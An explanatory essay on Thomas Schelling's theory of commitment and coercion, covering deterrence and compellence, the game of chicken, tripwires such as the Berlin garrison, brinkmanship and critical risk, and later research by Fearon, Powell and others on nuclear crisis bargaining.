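# Commitment, Audience Costs and Escalation: From Schelling's Threats to Automated Retaliation

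## Threats, bluffs and the problem of being believed

A threat of war works only if the rival believes that the state making it would really fight. In the theory of strategy, a commitment is a step a government takes to change what the other side expects, by making it damaging or impossible for itself to back down later. The step may be a public pledge, a garrison in the path of an invasion, or a machine set to retaliate without further orders. Commitments can settle disputes without fighting, but they can also lead two states into a war that neither wanted, since both may bind themselves before either learns what the other has done.

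Governments need commitments because a rival may dread a war and still ignore the threat of it. Suppose a government threatens to answer the seizure of a small island with a war that would ruin both countries. Its rival can reply that once the island is gone, the war would bring the threatener nothing but ruin, so the threatener will protest and let the island go. Threatening a more destructive war only strengthens this reply.

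Thomas Schelling (1921–2016), an American economist, built a theory around this difficulty. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020) traces the modern study of coercion largely to him. He taught at Yale and Harvard, served in government, worked for the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the American military, and won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2005. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) he treated most conflicts as bargaining, in which what one side can get depends on what the other does. He studied the exploitation of potential force rather than its use on the battlefield. He argued that enemies nearly always share an interest, if only in avoiding a war that would damage both, and that conflict and common interest belonged in one theory. This was less obvious at the time than it sounds. John Strachey, a former British defence minister, told Schelling that he had thought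 of the two as separate before reading the book.

*Arms and Influence* (1966) applied the argument to military power in the nuclear age. Its first chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, distinguishes brute force, where a state takes what it wants, from coercion, where it uses its power to hurt so that someone else chooses to hand it over. Unlike brute force, which succeeds when it is used, the power to hurt succeeds best when it is held in reserve, and a threat has already failed if the state has to carry it out.

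### Deterring and compelling

Deterrence means using a threat to stop someone from doing something, as when the United States threatened to fight if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe. Schelling coined the word compellence for using a threat to make someone do or undo something. In one of his examples, from June 1945, French troops had occupied northern Italy's Aosta Valley, which France meant to annex. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it withdrew, and the threat worked.

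Compellence is usually harder than deterrence, for reasons Schelling set out in *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of *Arms and Influence*. A state that deters can prepare and then wait, because the other side has to move first. A driver parked across a road only has to sit still to deter others from hitting him, but a driver who wants to make him move has to approach too fast to stop. Compellence also needs a deadline that leaves the target enough time to comply. The demand is often vaguer too, since "go back" doesn't specify how far, whereas "stop where you are" is clear. The target also has to believe that giving way will end the matter, because it has little reason to meet a first demand if it expects a second. The distinction is less clear when a state threatens a rival to make it stop something already under way, such as a blockade or flights over its territory. The demand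 sounds like deterrence, but the state making it faces the timing problems of compellence.

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, or in the risk of war. On 22 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any country in the Western hemisphere as a Soviet attack on itself, requiring "a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union". Going from one missile to general nuclear war would have been an enormous escalation. Schelling thought the announcement itself raised the danger somewhat, whether or not Kennedy meant it, because officials would have read it as policy.

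Credibility is the degree to which the other side believes that a threat or promise would be carried out. Schelling remarked that nobody seemed to doubt that federal troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France. Washington therefore had to work hard to convince others that it would defend France, which it hardly needed to do for California.

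A bluff is a threat that its maker does not intend to carry out. In 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that American generals were bluffing when they talked of holding Berlin by force. Khrushchev then threatened to use rockets, though Schelling supposed he may have had none to launch at Washington at the time.

Bluffing in that sense covers only part of the subject. Schelling imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house and a seller who knows it. The buyer hides nothing about his finances or tastes, but declares that he is firmly resolved not to pay more than $16,000. If the seller gives in, did the buyer fool him, or tell him the truth about his resolve? The buyer himself may not have known what he would do if the tactic failed. Two governments that knew each other's armies and interests perfectly would still face this uncertainty,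 which a simple game can isolate.

### The game of chicken

In *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*, published in the late 1950s, the philosopher Bertrand Russell compared the nuclear policies of East and West to a sport in which two reckless youths race their cars towards each other along a white line, and the first to swerve earns the other's contempt. Russell was describing what the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, called brinkmanship, the practice of deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster so that the other side gives way first. Russell complained that the youths risk only their own lives, while statesmen who do the same put everyone else at risk too.

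The game models a crisis in which two states, A and B, claim the same territory. Each can stand firm or yield. If only one stands firm, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both yield, they compromise and get 5 each. If both stand firm, they go to war and get −40 each. The units are arbitrary, but the payoffs make war a far greater loss than the territory is a gain. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

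| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 5, 5 | 0, 10 |
| A stands firm | 10, 0 | −40, −40 |

Any payoffs that fall in the same order make the same kind of game. *Game of Chicken* (2006), a glossary entry, uses 1, 0, −1 and −100.

An equilibrium is a combination of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. Compromise is not an equilibrium, because if B is going to yield, A does better to stand firm and take 10 instead of 5. Neither is war, because either side would be 40 better off if it yielded. That leaves two equilibria in which each side chooses with certainty: A stands firm and B yields, or the reverse. Each side prefers the one in which the other yields, and the payoffs give no reason to expect one rather than the other. If B becomes convinced that A will stand firm, B's best choice is to yield, so each side has a strong reason to convince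 the other that it will stand firm.

There is a third equilibrium, in what game theorists call mixed strategies. Rasmusen (2005) defines a mixed strategy as a rule that assigns probabilities to actions where a pure strategy picks one. Let p be the probability that B stands firm. A's expected payoffs are then:

- from standing firm, 10(1 − p) − 40p = 10 − 50p
- from yielding, 5(1 − p) + 0p = 5 − 5p

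A leaves its choice to chance only when these two expected payoffs are equal, because otherwise it would always choose the option with the larger one. Setting 10 − 50p = 5 − 5p gives p = 1/9. The game is symmetrical, so A also stands firm with probability 1/9. War occurs if both sides stand firm, which has a probability of 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, or about 1.2 per cent. Each side's expected payoff is 40/9, or roughly 4.4, which is less than the 5 each would get from a guaranteed compromise.

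The 1/9 is more naturally read as each government's doubt about what the other will do than as a random choice. The doubt arises when neither has found a way to settle the question in its own favour. War remains possible even though both sides know everything about each other's interests and neither makes a mistake. Over 56 such crises, the chance of at least one war passes one half. Making war more terrible does lower the risk. If its payoff is −400 instead of −40, each side stands firm with probability 1/81 and war comes on average once in 6,561 crises.

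### Reasoning back from the last move

In the table both sides choose at once, but threats usually come in a sequence. Suppose A holds the territory and says it will fight if B occupies it. B moves first. If B stays out, A gets 10 and B gets 0. If B occupies the territory, A must either concede, which gives A 0 and B 10, or fight, which gives each side −40.

We can solve such a game by starting from the last move. Once B's troops have arrived, A prefers 0 to −40 and concedes. B can predict this, so it moves in and gets 10 rather than the 0 it would get by staying out. A's threat makes no difference because both sides know that A will still be free to concede, and that it will.

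A threat that A would not carry out can still be part of an equilibrium. Suppose A plans to fight if B moves in, and B plans to stay out. Neither side gains by changing its own plan, because B would face a war if it moved in and A already has its 10. The plans are in equilibrium only because B stays out and A never has to fight. Game theorists therefore add a stricter requirement, subgame perfection, under which each side's plan must also be its best choice at every point the game could reach. A's plan fails this requirement because A would do better not to fight once B had moved in.

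If A can no longer concede, B compares −40 with 0 and stays out, so A gets 10 instead of 0. A therefore benefits from losing an option. Schelling considered it the central paradox of bargaining that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself.

Schelling also used a payoff matrix to show that a threat can be plausible even if it would hurt the threatener more than the target, contrary to the game theorists R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. He compared two games that differed in how much the threatener would suffer by carrying out the threat. The target's best reply was the same in both, since it depended only on whether the target believed that the threatener had to act. Schelling's historical case is the Hungarian uprising of 1956. In his reading, Western governments stayed out because Moscow seemed likely to react with force and Hungary did not seem worth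 the risk. They did not have to believe that war would hurt them more than it hurt the Soviet bloc. A threat is still harder to believe when carrying it out would do the threatener more damage.

Backward reasoning assumes that A will calculate coolly at the last move, and an opponent who doubts this may give way. In Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, the London police leave a chemist alone because he carries explosives and they believe he would set them off. Schelling took such cases seriously, but he thought a responsible government could hardly keep up the appearance of a fanatic. He expected Soviet leaders to suppose that Washington would think again and offer what his children called "one more chance". He also wrote that theory built on the assumption of rationality might turn out to be either a good approximation of real behaviour or a caricature.

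### Commitment, warning and the "commitment problem"

Some statements that sound like threats need no commitment behind them. Schelling proposed the word "warning" for a statement that only reports what the speaker would want to do anyway. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would gladly call them. If he says he will shoot but would rather not, he is making a threat. A state that has bound itself so that fighting would be its best choice is also giving a warning when it says so.

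Warnings can also fail because they are not believed. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes how Japan and Russia went to war in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan and thought that it would not dare to attack. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance of winning if it struck at once. Japan knew more than Russia did about the quality of its reformed army, but the Russians had no reason to take its word, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan. Japan had no safe way to prove what it knew, even though it was willing to fight and so did not lack commitment.

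Fearon also popularized the phrase "commitment problem", which is easy to confuse with the subject of this theory. He meant states' inability to bind themselves to keep a peace deal that both would prefer to war. He illustrates this with two gunslingers in a place with no sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can believably promise to leave the other alone.

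The same thing can happen between states when striking first brings a large advantage. Suppose two states could divide a territory, whichever attacks first wins it with probability 0.8, and war costs each side the equivalent of a tenth of the territory. Attacking first is then worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 of the territory to either side, so keeping the peace would require giving each at least 0.7, which adds up to more than the whole territory. If both attacked together with even chances, each would expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, which is worse than an equal split. In general, no division is safe from attack when the gain in the chance of winning from going first rather than second exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war.

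Fearon doubted that this extreme case had often occurred. He pointed out that even in July 1914, leaders who believed strongly in attacking first did not reason that way. He thought first-strike advantages were more likely to make other disputes harder to settle by leaving fewer workable bargains. He put more weight on preventive war, in which a declining state attacks because its rising rival cannot bind itself not to exploit its strength later. Powell (2006) argued that disputes over things that seem impossible to divide, which Fearon had treated as a separate and less convincing cause of war, are also commitment problems.

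In the island crisis a state cannot convince others that it would fight, whereas in Fearon's cases it cannot convince them that it would refrain. Schelling's use of "the commitment problem" in 1960 for the difficulty of binding oneself to a threat adds to the confusion, but political scientists now generally follow Fearon. Schelling was also interested in binding promises, and noted that ancient rulers exchanged hostages to make agreements hold where trust was lacking. A king who sends his daughter to live at his enemy's court gives a strong pledge of peace, provided the enemy believes he cares about her.

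## Commitment: giving up the choice to back down

A king with a daughter at his enemy's court gains by making it more painful for himself to break the peace. In "An Essay on Bargaining", the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling argued that people can similarly strengthen a demand or a threat by making it harder for themselves to back down. Bargaining power is usually thought to come instead from strength, money, skill and room for manoeuvre.

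The argument concerns disputes in which a range of possible deals would suit both sides better than no deal.

1. Both sides would accept any deal in the range if the alternative were no deal at all.
2. For every deal in the range, at least one side would have settled for less, and the other side knows it.
3. How much each side holds out for therefore depends on how far it expects the other to give way.
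4. If one side visibly makes itself unable to accept less than a certain share, the other can only take what remains or go without a deal.
5. What remains is still better than no deal, so the other side takes it.

The house buyer, who would pay up to $20,000, can put himself in this position by making an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At $16,500, the house would then cost him $21,500, more than it is worth to him. When he says that he won't go above $16,000, he is telling the truth, and the seller must take that price or lose the sale.

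Schelling allowed that an angry seller might keep the house out of spite, so the argument can fail at the last step. It also assumes that only one side has bound itself. If the seller had already made his own bet that he wouldn't accept less than $19,000, there would be no sale. It doesn't follow that weakness always helps, but Schelling claimed that strength and skill can be handicaps in bargaining. For example, a man who threatens to stab himself on a stranger's porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to collect if his eyes are bloodshot.

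### Ways of giving up the choice

To keep B out of the territory, A has to change its own last choice before B moves. That choice is between conceding, with a payoff of 0, and fighting, with a payoff of −40. A can make conceding impossible, attach a penalty of more than 40 to conceding, or leave the decision to someone who would rather fight.

An army can commit itself to fighting by making retreat impossible. An enemy may keep advancing on an army that has a bridge behind it, because he expects the army to cross it when he gets close. Once the army has burnt the bridge, he has to decide whether to attack troops who can only fight. The Greek commander Xenophon got the same effect by placing his men with their backs to an impassable ravine. In the 1950s Chiang Kai-shek, whose Nationalist government had fled from mainland China to Taiwan, moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island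 close to the mainland that they could hardly have left under fire. Schelling pointed out that this bound the United States as well as Chiang, since Washington had promised to defend Taiwan and would probably have had to rescue his army.

A government can also delegate the decision to an agent with other incentives. Suppose A hands it to a general for whom giving up the territory would be a disgrace worth −50. He would rather fight, which is worth −40 to him, and B has to reckon with his preferences instead of A's. During the American presidential campaign of 1964, some people proposed giving commanders in the field authority to use nuclear weapons. Schelling thought part of the motive was to replace civilian hesitation with military boldness, or at least to make it look that way to the enemy. Other agents are useful because they have no discretion. American officials negotiating over tariffs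 can hold firm if a law fixes their position and Congress will not meet in time to change it.

If a threat is carried out automatically, nobody can later decide to back down. A time lock on a bank vault protects the clerk because he cannot open the vault, however badly a robber frightens him. Governments have tried to get close to this with standing orders. A Norwegian directive of 1949 required officers to mobilize after an armed attack whether or not the government ordered it, and to treat any order to stop as false. Switzerland had issued a similar order to its soldiers in 1940. Schelling thought both governments were mainly concerned with discipline and morale, but he saw that such orders could also deter an invader who knew of them. The orders still depend on soldiers to obey them, while a doomsday machine would retaliate by itself.

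Cutting communication can stop a government from going back on a commitment. If it sends a messenger with a final offer and cannot reach him before the deadline, it can't soften the offer. Being out of reach also protects people from threats. Schelling suggested, without much confidence that it was practical, that a law confining a kidnap victim's friends and relatives would leave the kidnapper with nobody to ask for a ransom. The secret ballot gives voters similar protection, because people who cannot prove how they voted have little to fear from anyone who tries to dictate their vote. But a government that cuts communication may not hear that its rival has already committed itself.

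Under the "last clear chance" doctrine in accident law, blame falls on whoever could still have prevented a collision when the other party no longer could. In a contest of threats, the side that has already lost that chance often has the advantage. In October 1962, the American navy blockaded Cuba and waited. Washington had announced the blockade so publicly that it could hardly let a Soviet ship through, while Moscow still had time to turn its ships round. The blockade could not remove the missiles already on the island, but it left the next dangerous move to the Soviets.

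A tripwire is a small force whose destruction, both sides expect, would draw its country into war. The journalist Walter Lippmann compared such a force to a jeweller's plate-glass window, which anyone can break but not without making a noise. When the American government asked Congress for authority to station army divisions in Europe in peacetime, it argued that their purpose was to convince Moscow that an attack would automatically involve the United States, not to defeat the Soviet army. In the numerical crisis, a tripwire leaves A free to concede, but A would then have to abandon its dead. The tripwire works if abandoning them would hurt A by more than 40, or if B thinks it would.

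### When a commitment fails

Whichever device A chooses, B must know about it and believe that A cannot undo it. B must also understand what would trigger it and still be able to avoid triggering it. Most failures of commitment come from neglecting one of these conditions.

A general who burns the bridge behind him unseen by the enemy gives up his retreat without deterring an attack, because the enemy still expects him to run. Something similar happened in Korea in 1950, when American-led forces were advancing north towards the Yalu river, the border with China. China tried to warn that it would fight, but the Americans missed the warnings, misunderstood them or did not believe them. China then sent its armies into Korea in secret, which allowed it to surprise the American-led forces but not to halt their advance by showing its strength. Schelling thought an early, visible entry might have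 persuaded the American-led command to settle for the ground it had already taken.

A visible commitment like the buyer's bet can still be cancelled. The seller can look for the third person and offer him a small sum to call off the bet. The third person has a reason to accept, since he gets nothing if the house sells for $16,000. The buyer can make it too expensive for the seller to find and buy off everyone by betting with many people.

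If a threat's terms are vague, both sides have a reason, once B has acted, to prefer a reading under which A need not respond, because carrying out the threat would hurt both. President Eisenhower and Dulles announced that the United States might or might not respond to an attack on Quemoy, depending on whether it seemed to be part of an attack on Formosa. A red line is a limit that a government publicly warns its rival not to cross, and one this vague lets the rival hope for the milder reading. In Berlin, the Western powers were clearly bound to defend the western sectors, where their troops were, but their obligations to the city as a whole were much less clear. When the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, they decided that those obligations did not require force. To leave less room for such readings, Schelling advised tying a threat to acts that everyone can see, such as carrying a weapon, even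 if the threatener really cares about how the weapon is used.

The rival must also have a way to comply. If A bound itself to fight whatever B did, B would get −40 either way and have no reason to stay out. A's threat therefore needs an assurance that A will hold back if B does. When Xenophon had to attack a hill, he left its defenders an escape route. A deadline can also make compliance impossible. Schelling remarked that it would be useless to threaten to bomb Cuba next Thursday unless the Russians were out by next month. If the Soviet ships could not have been recalled in 1962, the blockade could only have led to a clash.

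### Salami tactics

A commitment that meets these conditions for a large attack may still fail against a series of small ones. Salami tactics take something in slices, each too small to trigger the response that seizing the whole would bring. Schelling credited their invention to children. In his example, a child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. States use the same tactics when they stop a convoy or fly over a border. They call the act an accident if the other side objects, and otherwise repeat it and treat it as a right.

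This works because each loss is too small to fight over. Suppose A would lose 45 in standing if it gave up the whole territory at once. Conceding would then leave it at −45, so it would rather fight, at −40. B instead takes the territory in ten equal slices, and A loses one unit of territory and 4.5 of standing with each. A gives up each slice because losing 5.5 is better than fighting a war that would set it back by more than 40. After ten slices A is at −45, worse than the −40 it would have had by fighting at the start. This assumes that the loss of standing is divided equally among the slices, and that A never looks ahead to the next one.

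One remedy is to divide the threat into small steps as well. If a man is about to kick a dog, it's better to threaten him with a small punishment for each step he takes towards it than with a large one for the kick. Donors can cut foreign aid a little each time the recipient misuses some. This is easier to believe than a threat to end all aid, and after the first few cuts the recipient will expect the rest. A threat of nuclear war is much harder to divide. Schelling also saw some use in a reputation for occasionally reacting to a trespass that others would overlook, because a rival then can't be sure that any trespass is small enough to be safe. A third remedy is to defend a place too small to be taken bit by bit, and he thought the West had found one in Berlin.

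### The garrison in Berlin

West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, and its Western garrison could not have held it against the Soviet army. Schelling asked what 7,000 American troops, or 12,000 Allied ones, could do, and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." He argued that their deaths would guarantee that the fighting went on, because the pride and reputation of the United States were at stake and there was no graceful way out. He concluded that they could apparently hold off the whole Red Army, which had not dared to cross into West Berlin. He was making one claim about how Americans would react to the deaths and another about why the Soviet army stayed out.

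Musgrave and Ward tested the American reaction in *The tripwire effect* (2023), using conjoint and vignette survey experiments. Conjoint experiments randomly vary several features of a scenario to measure how much each one changes people's answers. Vignette experiments give groups of people versions of a short story that differ in chosen details. Attacks on troops stationed abroad had, at best, a far weaker effect than many analysts and policymakers assume. Musgrave and Ward's earlier working paper, *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), had found that such attacks raised support for escalation only modestly. The answers fitted a wish for revenge better than a concern for reputation, which counts against Schelling's explanation because he relied heavily on reputation.

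Some survey evidence suggests otherwise. The political scientist Michael Tomz asked Americans about a president who threatened to drive out an invader but did not follow through. They disapproved more strongly when they read that 20 Americans had died in the first fighting. However, that president had also made an explicit threat, unlike one who stations a garrison without saying anything.

Past attacks on American forces also offer little support for Schelling's argument. Reiter and Poast, in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), describe how German submarines attacked two American destroyers in October 1941 and killed 126 men. President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, the public showed no outrage, and naval recruitment fell by 15 per cent. After American peacekeepers died in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, the United States eventually brought its troops home. The comparison with Berlin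 is loose because none of these forces was guarding the border of a treaty ally, but the cases show that a government can still back down after its soldiers have died.

Reiter and Poast add a second objection, which would hold even if the deaths did create a strong wish to fight. An attacker may hope to win before help arrives and then dig in. This fait accompli would increase the defender's losses from fighting. If A would now lose 60 instead of 40 in a war because it has to reconquer the territory, a penalty of 45 for conceding is no longer enough to make it fight.

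Their main evidence comes from Korea. In March 1949 Kim Il Sung, the leader of North Korea, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said up to 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin refused, partly because the Americans would interfere. By September the North Koreans estimated that between 500 and 2,400 Americans remained. In April 1950 Stalin agreed, after Kim promised victory within days. Stalin wanted the war to be so quick that Southerners and Americans "should not have time to come to their senses". He evidently worried that the United States might fight, as it soon did, but the small force that remained did not deter him because he expected to win before the Americans could respond.

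This is good evidence that Stalin counted troops and cared about speed, but weaker evidence about why the larger force had deterred him, because 20,000 soldiers are harder to abandon as well as harder to overrun. Reiter and Poast accept that a large deployment might also show greater willingness to fight, and they do not claim that the withdrawal alone caused the invasion. The communists had also won the Chinese civil war in the meantime. In Reiter and Poast's other case, Belgium in 1914, Britain had no troops in the country. The German general Alfred von Schlieffen had written in 1912 that a march through Belgium would be very difficult if the English army was there. His remark supports their view that a large British force could have deterred Germany, but it is little evidence of what a small one would have done.

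Military strength also matters in research on how allies see these deployments. In *Trivial Tripwires?* (2022), Brian Blankenship and Erik Lin-Greenberg studied which military activities reassure an ally that its protector will help. According to *Reassurance and Deterrence in Asia*, a commentary on their article, they showed that some activities reassure more than others, and that reassurance depends on capability as well as resolve. However, a deployment that reassures an ally does not necessarily deter an enemy, and an ally may have its own reasons for wanting more troops.

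Historians studying why the Soviet army stayed out of West Berlin now have archives that were closed when Schelling wrote. Reiter and Poast report that neither Stalin in 1948 nor Khrushchev in the 1950s and early 1960s intended to invade. Soviet and East German leaders discussed the East German economy, the flow of refugees and the possibility of closing access to the city, but not an invasion, even as a contingency. On this evidence, the garrison did not stop an attack, because nobody was planning one.

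Schelling partly answers this in his book, where he observes that if a threat is in place before anyone considers the forbidden act, they may never be tempted and so never have to decide against it. We would expect to find no invasion plan in the archive if the garrison had made invasion unthinkable, but also if Moscow had never wanted the city enough to fight for it. The documents therefore remove his best evidence without proving him wrong. The fait accompli objection is also weaker for Berlin than for Korea, as Reiter and Poast acknowledge, because capturing the city might not have given Soviet forces better ground to defend or resources for their army.

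The claim that the soldiers' deaths would guarantee a wider war is the hardest part to defend, but Schelling described the threat more cautiously on the following pages. Washington had never specified what it would do if the Soviet army attacked West Berlin, and Schelling wrote that its real threat was "to initiate a process that may quickly get out of hand". A garrison can deter in this way even if its government could still back down after losing it, as long as the attacker cannot be sure that the fighting would stop there.

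## Shared risk: threats that leave something to chance

A government that would never choose a nuclear war can still take steps that might lead to one. It can put its bombers on alert or order its pilots to fly close to a rival's aircraft, and it won't fully control what happens next. Schelling proposed using this risk as a threat in "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, as his second answer to the problem of being believed. The government only has to show its rival that, if the dispute goes on, war might start even if the government never decides to fight.

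In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling pictured two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff, each trying to make the other give in. A threat to jump is hard to believe because both would die. But either climber can raise the risk that both fall by moving closer to the edge, standing on one foot or dancing about on loose gravel. Schelling thought of the brink as a curved slope rather than a sharp edge, so neither climber knows exactly where a foot would slip. The first climber to decide that the dispute isn't worth the danger gives way.

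This is brinkmanship, which Schelling described as "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war". Russell credited the word to Dulles, but the psychologist David Barash, in *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance*, traces it to Adlai Stevenson, a Democratic presidential candidate who in 1956 accused Dulles of boasting about brinkmanship. For Schelling, the purest example in international affairs was a fighter pilot buzzing another aircraft. The pilot doesn't mean to collide, but neither he nor the other crew can be sure that he won't.

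### Critical risk

Suppose B has moved into the disputed territory. So far A has had to choose between conceding, for 0, and fighting, for −40, and it has conceded. Now A can also take a step that carries a probability r of war. If war doesn't break out, B withdraws and A gets 10. A's expected payoff from the step is

10(1 − r) − 40r = 10 − 50r.

This is better than conceding as long as r is below 1/5. In general, the highest chance of war that a side will accept rather than concede is

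critical risk = (win − concede) / (win − war) = (10 − 0) / (10 + 40) = 20 per cent.

A's threat to fight was not believable because it meant certain war, but a threat to run a 15 per cent risk of war is believable if A expects B to give way. The 1/9 found earlier for the game of chicken is lower because a state that yields in that game gets 5 if the other yields too. Here B is already standing firm, so A gets nothing by conceding.

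In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Powell (2003) defines a state's resolve in much the same way, as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike it would run in order to prevail. Resolve rises with the value of winning and with the cost of conceding, including any loss of reputation. It falls as war becomes worse. If war were worth −400, the critical risk would be 10/410, or 2.4 per cent. Two nuclear arsenals don't simply cancel each other out, because the states may differ in resolve. If B valued the territory at 5 instead of 10, its critical risk would be 5/45, or about 11 per cent, and A could raise the risk beyond what B would accept.

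If A raises the risk from 4 per cent to 8 and then to 12, B gives way at 12, well below A's limit of 20. But if B knows both limits, it knows it will have to give way eventually, so it does better to give way at the start, before running any risk. The same holds if B knows only that A is more resolute. Powell concludes that brinkmanship crises occur only when the states are unsure which of them is more resolute.

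### When neither side knows the other's limit

Suppose B's critical risk might be 20 per cent, like A's, or only 5 per cent, and A doesn't know which. A considers a step that carries a 6 per cent risk of war. If there is no war, B must either withdraw or face a second such step. An irresolute B withdraws. If B holds on, A realizes that it is resolute and gives up. Let q be the probability that B is irresolute. A's expected payoff from the step is

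0.94 × 10q − 0.06 × 40 = 9.4q − 2.4.

A should therefore take the step if it thinks there is more than about a one-in-four chance that B is irresolute. If B is resolute, both sides have run a 6 per cent risk of war and A has gained nothing.

A crisis can go much further if both sides keep hoping that the other is about to give way. A state that has survived one step weighs only the risk of the next. Even if neither state would have accepted a risk above 20 per cent at the beginning, they may take five steps that each carry a risk of 6 per cent, for a total risk of 1 − 0.94⁵, or about 27 per cent.

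Powell (1987), in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, gave critical risk a firmer basis in game theory by modelling a crisis as a sequence of moves between states with incomplete information: each knows its own resolve but is uncertain about its rival's. MAD, or mutual assured destruction, means that each side could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. In outline, each state can quit or hold on at a somewhat greater risk that events will get out of control. The crisis ends when one side quits or control is lost.

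In *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988), Powell found that it is misleading to call such a crisis a contest of resolve, because the more resolute state may lose. For example, if A would accept a 20 per cent risk and B only 15, but A believes that B would probably accept 30, A may quit first. Powell also found that greater resolve can make a state less likely to win, and that reducing misperception can make a crisis less stable, so better intelligence about a rival doesn't always help.

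In the brinkmanship model, a state may be very reluctant to raise the risk and still do so because it is even more reluctant to back down. The model is therefore compatible with cautious leaders, and Powell complains that some historians have treated the caution of real statesmen as evidence against it.

These early models leave out military power. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell, 2015) adds it, with the trade-off that using more of it also raises the risk. The challenger uses less power when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. This fits the restraint India and Pakistan showed in the Kargil War of 1999.

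Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, reaches a different conclusion by assuming that nuclear risk builds up with the time spent fighting. In his model, a conventional war can turn into a nuclear exchange, at a rate n, or end in an ordinary victory, at a rate α/[p(1 − p)], where p is the defender's chance of winning and α sets how quickly wars end. Evenly matched armies fight longest, so they run the greatest risk of a nuclear exchange. If n and α are both 1, that risk is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent, when p is one half, but only about 8 per cent when p is 0.9.

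A state that fears escalation may therefore use more force to end the fighting quickly. Schram suggests this is one reason the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so decisively, despite the possibility of Western intervention. His result assumes that the risk of escalation depends more on how long a war lasts than on how violently it begins. He leaves to later research the cases where a larger first attack is itself more likely to start a nuclear war.

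### Commitment, shared risk and feigned madness

Full commitment and brinkmanship both put pressure on a rival, but they carry different dangers. If A has fully committed itself, it runs no risk of war if B gives way, but war is certain if B doesn't. A step with a 6 per cent risk of war exposes A to that risk even if B is about to withdraw, but A can still stop if B holds on. Brinkmanship also lets A start with a small step and see how B responds, which A can't do once it has fully committed itself.

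A leader who feigns madness wants his rival to think he would choose a war that any sane person would avoid. Schelling had heard of inmates in mental institutions who sometimes got their way by making clear they might slit their own veins. The climber doesn't need to seem mad, because loose gravel can give way under anyone.

Feigned madness also has a weakness that the climber's threat lacks. The political scientists Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott point out in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2022) that a madman can't give the assurance a threat needs, because he may attack even if the target complies.

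### Nixon's secret alert

Richard Nixon tried to combine the two methods during the Vietnam War. According to the memoirs of his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's "Madman theory" was that the North Vietnamese should hear that he was obsessed with communism, that nobody could restrain him when he was angry and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. He expected their leader, Ho Chi Minh, to be in Paris begging for peace within two days. Nixon also told his adviser Henry Kissinger to shake his head at a meeting with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and say that the president was out of control.

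In October 1969 Nixon backed this up with a secret nuclear alert. In Operation Giant Lance, 18 B-52 bombers armed with thermonuclear weapons flew towards Soviet airspace, turned away at the last minute and circled nearby. Pauly and McDermott, drawing on the political scientist Scott Sagan's work, report that one base used untrained crews to load the bombers. Two aircraft came so close to each other that Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, called the operation unsafe in a classified report.

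The alert did not bring the concessions Nixon wanted. Nguyen Co Thach, an aide to North Vietnam's chief negotiator, later told the historian Jeffrey Kimball that his side had understood that Nixon wanted to look unpredictable. They weren't impressed, because American troops were gradually leaving Vietnam and Nixon's "big stick" was getting smaller. Dobrynin also took Nixon's behaviour as a sign of weakness. In terms of critical risk, the withdrawals suggested that Washington didn't value winning enough to run much risk for it.

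The failure is stronger evidence against feigned madness than against shared risk. The North Vietnamese recognized that the madness was an act, whereas the danger of a collision or a loading accident was real. But Schelling's threat needs a risk that the other side can recognize, and Soviet leaders could hardly have been frightened by untrained loading crews they didn't know about. The bombers also flew towards the Soviet Union, while the concession had to come from Hanoi. A public alert aimed at the state that had to make the concession would have been a better test.

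### Do nuclear weapons help states get their way?

In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools of compellence. They studied more than 200 compellent threats, backed by military force, that states made between 1918 and 2001. Threats by nuclear states succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 32 per cent for threats by other states. Their explanation is that a compellent threat works best when the state making it could seize the disputed object itself or could punish the target without doing itself much harm. Nuclear weapons are little use for seizing territory, and using them would do the user great harm.

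Matthew Kroenig argues in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018) that having more nuclear weapons than a rival helps a state win a crisis. His data are 52 observations from 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. The side with the larger arsenal achieved its goals in 54 per cent of cases, and the side with the smaller one in 15 per cent. He explains this with the brinkmanship model. A state with a larger arsenal can destroy more of its enemy's weapons, so it expects to suffer less in a nuclear war. If this improved A's war payoff from −40 to −30, its critical risk would rise from 20 to 25 per cent.

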